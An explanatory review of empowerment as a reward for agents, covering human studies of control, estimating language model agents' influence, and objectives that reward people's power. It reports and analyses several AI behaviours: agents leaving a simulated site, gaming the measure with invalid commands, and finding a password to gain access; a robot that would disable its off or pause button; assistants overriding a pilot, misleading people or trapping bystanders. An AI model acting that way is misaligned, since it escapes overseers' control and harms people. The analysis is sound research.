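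The study was also too short to show whether a drive persists in a familiar environment. Nobody played *Crafter* for longer than 20 minutes, and each new life began on a new map, although 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played the similar game *Minecraft*.

### Choosing between control and chance

Experimenters can separate control from variety by offering people devices that differ only in how much control they give. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed three machines to 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Each machine had three slots, and putting a star in a slot produced a star that could be larger or smaller.

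The first machine produced the same size whichever slot the star went into. The second produced a different size for each slot, and the third produced random sizes. The choice of slot therefore carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the size in the second machine and none in the other two. Yiu and colleagues call the first machine "controllable" because its result is predictable, but its user can't influence the size.

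They then added a smaller slot to each machine and asked people to make an extra-small star. On the second machine, 46% of children and 81% of adults picked the new slot, compared with 33% expected by chance. This shows that people can recognise control and use it for an assigned task, but not that they find it rewarding.

Asking people which machine to keep comes closer to testing motivation. When they imagined working to make new things, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the second machine. When they imagined playing, 31% of children and 59% of adults chose it, and more people chose the random machine than when they imagined working.

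The preference was weaker in play than in work, and the children's choices in play were close to chance. If people valued control mainly for its own sake, we might expect the preference to be at least as strong in play. Adults still chose the second machine for play nearly twice as often as expected by chance, so control may have had some appeal without a task. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children might be especially sensitive to information gain, which would make the random machine interesting until they realised there was nothing to learn from it. We can't tell from one answer to an imaginary choice whether they would soon have become bored with it.

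In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. In one, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. When asked about brighter things, 71% and 88% chose the one that controlled brightness. Both machines offered 1.58 bits of empowerment, so these choices must have depended on the task. Most participants preferred control over the property they had been asked to change, much as a power-seeking agent with an ordinary goal would.

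Older experiments with infants, reviewed by Yiu and colleagues, provide better evidence that control itself is rewarding. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to babies' feet, so that kicking moved the mobile. Three-month-olds learned to move it, and she concluded that their control over the results "seems to have become the reward". In similar experiments, babies turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or switch on lights. John Watson reported in 1972 that babies smiled and cooed when their actions consistently caused an effect, but not when the same effect happened independently of their actions.

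Watson's comparison is better evidence about motive than a correlation, because the babies saw the same effect in both cases and only their control over it differed. The babies with the pillow also kept turning their heads after they had stopped watching the results, except for a brief glance to check. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a drive for control persists after the effects become familiar. But the babies may have glanced because they were still finding out whether the pillow worked, and the head-turning may also have become a habit.

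None of these studies followed people over days or weeks as they used a device they had completely mastered. A direct test would teach people to operate a device until they could predict everything it did, then compare how long they kept using it with how long they watched someone else operate an identical one. If people kept using the first device after losing interest in watching the second, that would be evidence for a lasting reward from control.

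### Estimating the influence of language model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions the model writes, such as clicking on a link, and returns the results as text. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ask whether such an agent's influence can indicate its general ability without scoring it on tasks. They measure effective empowerment, which is the information that the agent's next action carries about a randomly chosen later state, averaged over the states the agent visits.

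Suppose an agent on a shop's website reaches the payment page in 10% of all runs, but in 80% of the runs where it clicks on "buy". Each run where it clicks on "buy" and later reaches the payment page contributes log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. The empowerment estimate is the average of such contributions over many actions and outcomes.

Song and colleagues can't count how often each page follows each action, because text can describe the same situation in many ways. Their estimator, EELMA, converts the texts into lists of numbers, then learns to pick out the agent's actual later observation from a batch that includes observations from other runs. It does this once using only the current observation and once using the action as well. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores, which is close to zero if knowing the action doesn't improve the predictions.

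Text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, have few enough states to calculate empowerment directly. Across states, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. The estimates were less reliable when another language model reworded the observations. In one such test on the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA estimated 0.025 bits, while the true value was 0.295.

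In the grid world, an agent's empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting. The grid and the available moves hadn't changed, so the agent's potential empowerment was the same, but it used its options less effectively.

They then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of simulated websites on which agents perform everyday tasks. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all older than the leading models of 2026. On three of the four websites, estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with performance. On the fourth, an online shop, there was no clear relation. Pooling all the websites reduced the correlation to 0.39. Simple measures of variety did worse, with the entropy of the agent's actions, for example, having a correlation of 0.09.

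These correlations use discounted reward, which is lower when an agent takes more steps to succeed. The results for three models on a copy of the discussion site Reddit show how much this matters:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

Of these three, o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest empowerment. Its successful runs took about 20 steps on average, compared with 14 for GPT-4o. Empowerment may therefore be a better measure of how much each action accomplishes than of whether the agent eventually succeeds.

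An agent can also have influence over things that don't matter to its task, like the useless switchboard described earlier. On the Reddit copy, Qwen left the simulated site in 41% of its runs, often for the real Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it finish the task. In a customer-service test where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had more empowerment than the larger ones because they invented invalid commands, and different commands produced different error messages.

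Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA can detect when an agent gains access to something important. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and put the username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, found them and logged in in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's average empowerment estimate was 0.27 bits when GPT-4o typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, but estimation errors can produce values below zero.

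The assigned tasks required the agent to log in, though searching for a password and using it to gain control of more of the site might look like power-seeking out of context. Song and colleagues point out that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and propose using the estimate to flag influential actions for closer inspection.

### From measuring empowerment to training on it

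Song and colleagues did not reward any of these agents. They ran existing models, recorded the models' actions and used EELMA to estimate empowerment afterwards. A high estimate therefore means that an agent's actions affected what happened next, not that the agent had learned to value having that effect. Ji and colleagues similarly note that neither Lidayan and colleagues nor Song and colleagues trained agents from scratch to maximise empowerment.

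Song and colleagues suggest using their measure as a training objective in future work, but warn that agents might then learn to exploit it or explore unsafely. The customer-service results suggest that an agent could exploit it, for example, by producing a greater variety of error messages, which would raise its estimated empowerment.

Researchers have already used a form of empowerment as an objective for language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies it to tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces, but the aim is to give influence to the user, not to the model. This is a research method, not evidence of how developers train their commercial models. Song and colleagues didn't study commercial training either, so their work doesn't show whether any developer rewards a model for its own influence, for novelty or for information gain.

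## Fading the reward, removing it, or directing it at people

Designers can use a control-based reward without leaving the agent with a lasting drive for influence. They can lower the reward's weight during training, reward only changes in empowerment, or remove the reward once the agent has learned from it. Some researchers keep the reward but base it on people's influence instead of the agent's.

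### Lowering the weight

Unlike information gain, empowerment does not shrink by itself as an agent learns, so a designer who wants its effect to end has to lower the weight β. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of doing this. Chen and colleagues adjusted the weight automatically during training but did not take it to zero. Behboudian and colleagues reduced it to zero in a method called PIES.

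Once β is zero, the objective is the task reward alone, so its best policy is also best for the task. But the agent may not have learned that policy yet, and may never learn it.

In the large room, the task gave a reward of 1 per step in the corner, and a robot starting in the nearest open cell stayed there if β was above about 0.81. Suppose a designer lowers β steadily from 2 to 0 over 10,000 runs. β falls below 0.81 after about 5,950 runs, and from then on the best policy is to walk to the corner. A robot that has already found the corner's reward and remembers it will do so, but one that never found it has to get there by accident. If one move in ten is random and the robot otherwise heads back to the open, its chance of making the four necessary moves in a row is about one in a million. With 100 steps per run, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching the corner before training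 ends.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* includes an experiment on this gap between the best policy and the learned one. Agents had to find an invisible path by trial and error. The experimenters added a tiny reward for stepping back onto known tiles, too small to change which policy was best. Success rates fell from 14–20% to 2–7% among the five types of agent with a memory. An empowerment bonus with a very small weight might do similar damage, although the reward added here was not empowerment.

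The same experiments suggest that timing matters. An episodic novelty bonus helped most of these agents when the only task reward came at the goal. When the task also rewarded each step of progress along the path, the bonus lowered success for four of the five agent types, in one case from 75% to 61%. Lowering the bonus's weight too early therefore loses its help, while waiting too long lets it interfere. Forbes and colleagues similarly criticize PIES, which protects the task by omitting the bonus for part of training.

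### Paying for changes in empowerment

A designer can instead pay the agent for moving from state s to state s′ according to the change in empowerment:

β[γE(s′) − E(s)]

This is the potential-based shaping described earlier, with empowerment as each state's score. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it doesn't change which policies are optimal. With β = 1, the discounted bonuses over a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are

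[γE(s₁) − E(s₀)] + γ[γE(s₂) − E(s₁)] + γ²[γE(s₃) − E(s₂)] + … = −E(s₀)

The term γE(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γE(s₁) in the second, and the other intermediate terms cancel in the same way. After n steps only γⁿE(sₙ) − E(s₀) is left, and the first term goes to zero as n grows if empowerment has an upper limit. The total then depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change.

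In the large room with γ = 0.9, a robot that stays in the corner receives 0.9 × 2.58 − 2.58 = −0.26 on every step. A robot that walks to an open cell and stays there gains 0.12 and 0.11 on its first two moves, then loses 0.23 and 0.25 on the next two and 0.37 on every step after that. The discounted total is −2.58 for both robots, so only the task reward can make one policy better than the other.

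This removes the lasting drive for influence. Without a task reward, all policies would score equally and the robot would have no reason to seek empowerment. The bonus can still affect how quickly the robot learns. Forbes and colleagues cite Wiewiora's result that this kind of shaping is equivalent to choosing the learner's starting values. In effect, the robot starts with a guess that open cells are valuable and corrects it with experience. The guess speeds up learning if the task reward is in the open and slows it if the reward is in the corner.

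The bonus must penalize decreases in empowerment as well as reward increases. Forbes and colleagues recall a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the reward each time it moved closer, and never reached the goal. A robot rewarded only for increases in empowerment could likewise walk back and forth between the corner and open space.

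Runs that end after a fixed number of steps cause another problem, because γⁿE(sₙ) remains in the total. The robot is therefore rewarded for finishing in an open cell, even if it loses some task reward by doing so. Grzes fixed this by setting the score of the final state to zero, which removes the term from the total.

An agent's estimate of its potential empowerment also changes as it learns. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to such changing scores, as long as the agent uses the same score for a state when it leaves as when it arrived.

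*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to convert an existing bonus into a harmless one. The agent collects the bonus as usual and then loses all of it at the last step. Forbes and colleagues report that their conversions kept agents from settling on a worse policy in tests on two small grid tasks. But the proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions, and they warn that most empowerment bonuses used in practice fail this requirement. In SEE, for example, the skill policy's reward depends on a state that the agent reaches later.

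Taking back all the bonuses at the end can also make learning difficult. With a bonus of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a run of 1,000 steps, the bonuses have a total discounted value of about 100 at the start. A deduction on the last step has to be about 2.3 million to cancel them, because discounting shrinks it so much. Forbes and colleagues also have a normalised version that uses an estimate of the average bonus, which should keep the final deduction smaller.

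### Using the bonus only in pretraining

A designer can also train an agent on empowerment first and then switch to the task reward. Mantiuk and colleagues did this with their DreamerV3 agents. Empowerment pretraining led to better results in unpredictable grids, so it still had some effect after the reward changed. But better performance doesn't show whether the agents still preferred places with more options.

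Training on the task removes an old habit only if the habit lowers task reward. Suppose a robot gets the same reward at two docks, one in a corner and one in the open. If it was pretrained on empowerment, it will probably find the open one first, and the task reward gives it no reason to switch. That habit is harmless, but a habit of collecting passwords could survive in the same way. To test for this, researchers could give pretrained agents a choice between options with equal task reward but different empowerment, and compare their choices with those of agents pretrained on novelty or not pretrained at all.

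A stricter arrangement trains one policy to explore with the bonus and a separate policy to learn from the explorer's records using only the task reward. The agent in *Never Give Up* came close to this because one of its policies had β = 0, but all of them shared a network. The task policy has no intrinsic reward to pursue, but it can learn only about places in the records. Mantiuk and colleagues' empowerment agent never left its starting room, so a task policy trained only on its records would have no data about a goal outside that room.

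Under all these methods, the agent still has reason to gain influence when that helps it do its task, as Lidayan and colleagues' task-reward agents did.

### Penalising changes in the agent's own options

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, discourages an agent from gaining power even as a means. The designer picks some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. The agent then loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

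r(task) − λ · average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the best value the agent could get for auxiliary goal i after the action, and λ scales the penalty. The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so it penalizes gaining options as much as losing them.

In the shared-lamp example, where the person's random presses leave the robot without control, suppose the auxiliary goals are "lamp on" and "lamp off". The robot can achieve either goal with probability 0.5 if it does nothing, and with certainty once it has unplugged the person's button. Unplugging the button therefore incurs a penalty of 0.5λ, whereas an empowerment objective would reward it.

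A robot with both incentives is penalized once for unplugging the button but keeps earning the reward afterward. The penalty doesn't recur because, once the button is unplugged, doing nothing leaves the robot's options unchanged. At the earlier values of β and γ, which made an extra bit worth 10 in total, λ must exceed about 20 to prevent the unplugging.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that such penalties measure what the agent can do, not what people can do. If a robot locks a person in a room the robot never needs to enter, its options and reward may not change. A designer who cares about people's options could measure those instead.

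### Rewarding a person's influence

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, did this by adding a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward:

r = r(original) + c · E(person)

The original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight. The assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants, because it clears a path and the person decides where to go.

In their grid tests, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and an assistant that didn't know the person's goal could move the blocks. When the person started in the centre, the empowerment assistant helped them reach the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from the person's moves succeeded in only half the trials if it treated every cell as a possible goal. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited next to the block, giving no further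 clues. With a correct list of only two possible goals, goal inference always succeeded and was faster, averaging 2.6 steps against 4.8.

Du and colleagues also had people land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant that could adjust their controls. The researchers used the variety of possible final states as a quick substitute for empowerment. The assistant made successful landings more common, but if c was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered. A craft can go in many directions until it lands, so the assistant had the same incentive to avoid landing as the robot had to avoid the corner.

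*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces potential empowerment with effective empowerment, which adds up over time the information that each of the person's actions carries about a later state. This rewards the assistant for increasing the influence of the actions the person actually takes. As in EELMA, neural networks compute the reward by comparing predictions made with and without the person's action.

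They prove that, over long enough horizons, a person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment, so quadrupling the empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state, tends to choose better actions, and has goals spread evenly over all states. The guarantee applies to the average over those goals, so someone who wants one particular outcome may still do worse.

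In the block grid with two blocks, this method eventually did about as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. On several harder versions with up to ten blocks, it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The scores for three kitchen layouts were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
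|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. The other trained assistants were weak baselines, however, since a random assistant matched or beat them in nearly every comparison. The partner was also a program trained to imitate human players rather than a person.

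*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested its method on real people. Its coding assistant learns from existing programs to complete only the predictable parts. A language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the assistant trains on the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three have a joint probability of 0.77 and all four have 0.31, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

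Among 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a baseline. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. But the method treats predictability as a sign that a choice gives the programmer little influence, though a default security setting, for example, may be very predictable and still matter a great deal.

### Sharing power among several people

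These assistants serve one person. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 proposal extends their measure of individual power, I, which counts the goals a person could reliably achieve, to a whole population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people, and ξ controls how much extra weight the measure gives to those with least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, while one with 1 bit and another with 3 give only 0.68. The formula also penalises taking away a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each, P is zero, but if one of them loses that bit, P becomes negative however much power the other gains.

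They then combine P over time and over chance events:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of [Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ)]^ρ

The parameter η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. With γ = 0.9 and both parameters equal to 1, two steps at 1 bit each give L = 0.07. Going from 0 bits to 2 gives −0.29, and going from 2 to 0 gives −0.20. The robot usually chooses actions that lead to a high L, but not always the one with the highest, because the measure may leave out something important.

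Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in simple situations. It would limit the number of options on a menu, because people make mistakes. In one case with ζ = 2, the best number of options is 19, which gives the person 2.40 bits. A menu of 100 options gives them only 1.51 bits, although a robot maximising channel capacity would count it as 6.64 bits.

The robot would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the person's γ is 0.99, obeying immediately gives a goal-attainment score of 0.891. Asking once raises the score to 0.964, but asking twice gives only 0.958 because of the added delay.

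The robot would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. If its help were valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. Rewarding human power can therefore give an AI system a lasting reason to protect itself, even though its own power isn't in the reward. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if accurate beliefs would leave them with less power.

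*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in simulation. A locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot wasn't given the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulation had only one person and no off switch, so it couldn't test whether the robot would distribute power fairly among people or let them stop it.

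### When helping one person harms another

The bystander figures mentioned earlier come from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), which placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then measured how much less empowerment the bystander had than with an assistant that acted at random.

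They prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to exceed any gains elsewhere. This is mostly bookkeeping, and it doesn't determine how often an assistant will make such choices. The experiments give these rates, from 100 layouts per row:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses, empowerment objective | Bystander loses, goal inference |
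|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. One that could move any box left a bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them would not have helped the user. This counts as disempowerment when the assistant is compared with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box, but not when it is compared with one that did nothing.

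The last row appears to favor the empowerment assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander to stop them interfering, while the empowerment assistant's calculations already assumed a bystander who moved at random. But if those calculations ignored the effect of freezing, the low rate may come from the way they estimated empowerment. An assistant that correctly predicted this effect might find that freezing the bystander increased the user's empowerment, just as unplugging the person's button increased the empowerment of the robot with the shared lamp.

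Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's task reward. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each could do, and the designer would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

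### Whether empowerment could replace human values

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, argues that an AI system designed to empower people wouldn't need to learn most of what they value, because nearly all long-term goals require similar things, such as health, knowledge and resources. If the system planned far enough ahead, increasing someone's power would lead to the same actions as pursuing what they want, for a wide range of values. The system would need to learn only people's short-term values, which he expects to be easier to model.

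Turner and colleagues' theorems on POWER support part of this. But people, like the robot in the hall with four doors, eventually have to give up options to get what they want, and an assistant rewarded only for their empowerment would try to stop them. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have fewer choices of holiday after having a child. Critics of Cannell add the examples of tourists who take a submarine trip and protesters who let someone tie them to a tree.

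Cannell accepts that an assistant focused on the long term would favour saving over spending, and suggests adjusting how far ahead it looks, but that may not be enough. Suppose a person's options grow with the logarithm of their savings, and they consider spending $100 of their $1,000 on a good meal. If savings grow at the same rate either way, the meal reduces their options by log₂(1,000/900) = 0.15 bits whether the assistant looks one year ahead or twenty. An assistant that values only options will therefore advise against the meal now, and against a similar meal next year. To recommend either meal, it would need a separate reason to count the enjoyment.

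Cannell suggests that even fun and curiosity exist because they tended to increase our ancestors' empowerment. His critics reply that this explains where people's desires came from but doesn't change what they desire. Someone who plays music for pleasure wants the pleasure, even if evolution favoured play because it taught useful skills. They add that the values furthest from empowerment may determine whether a future is worth having.

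An assistant could also increase someone's empowerment by changing what they want. If it persuaded a person to care only about money, they might end up with more options but abandon everything they used to value. Cannell replies that a very capable system could make the person rich more easily than it could brainwash them. That may often be true, but his argument relies on enrichment being easier, because the empowerment formula itself gives no reason to prefer either method.

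*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with current AI assistants, uses a broader idea of empowerment that includes people's capacity to act on their own values. It finds meaningful potential for disempowerment in these conversations, and suggests that training assistants to please users in the short term may contribute to it. Measuring channel capacity could miss this harm, because a person whose beliefs or values have been distorted may still have as many options as before.

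Heitzig and Potham's measure normally gives every possible goal equal weight, but as a compromise they suggest that an assistant could gradually give more weight to goals a person seems to have. If it learned these goals quickly, it would behave like an ordinary assistant that tries to infer what the person wants. Learning more slowly would keep more options open in case it was wrong or the person changed their mind.
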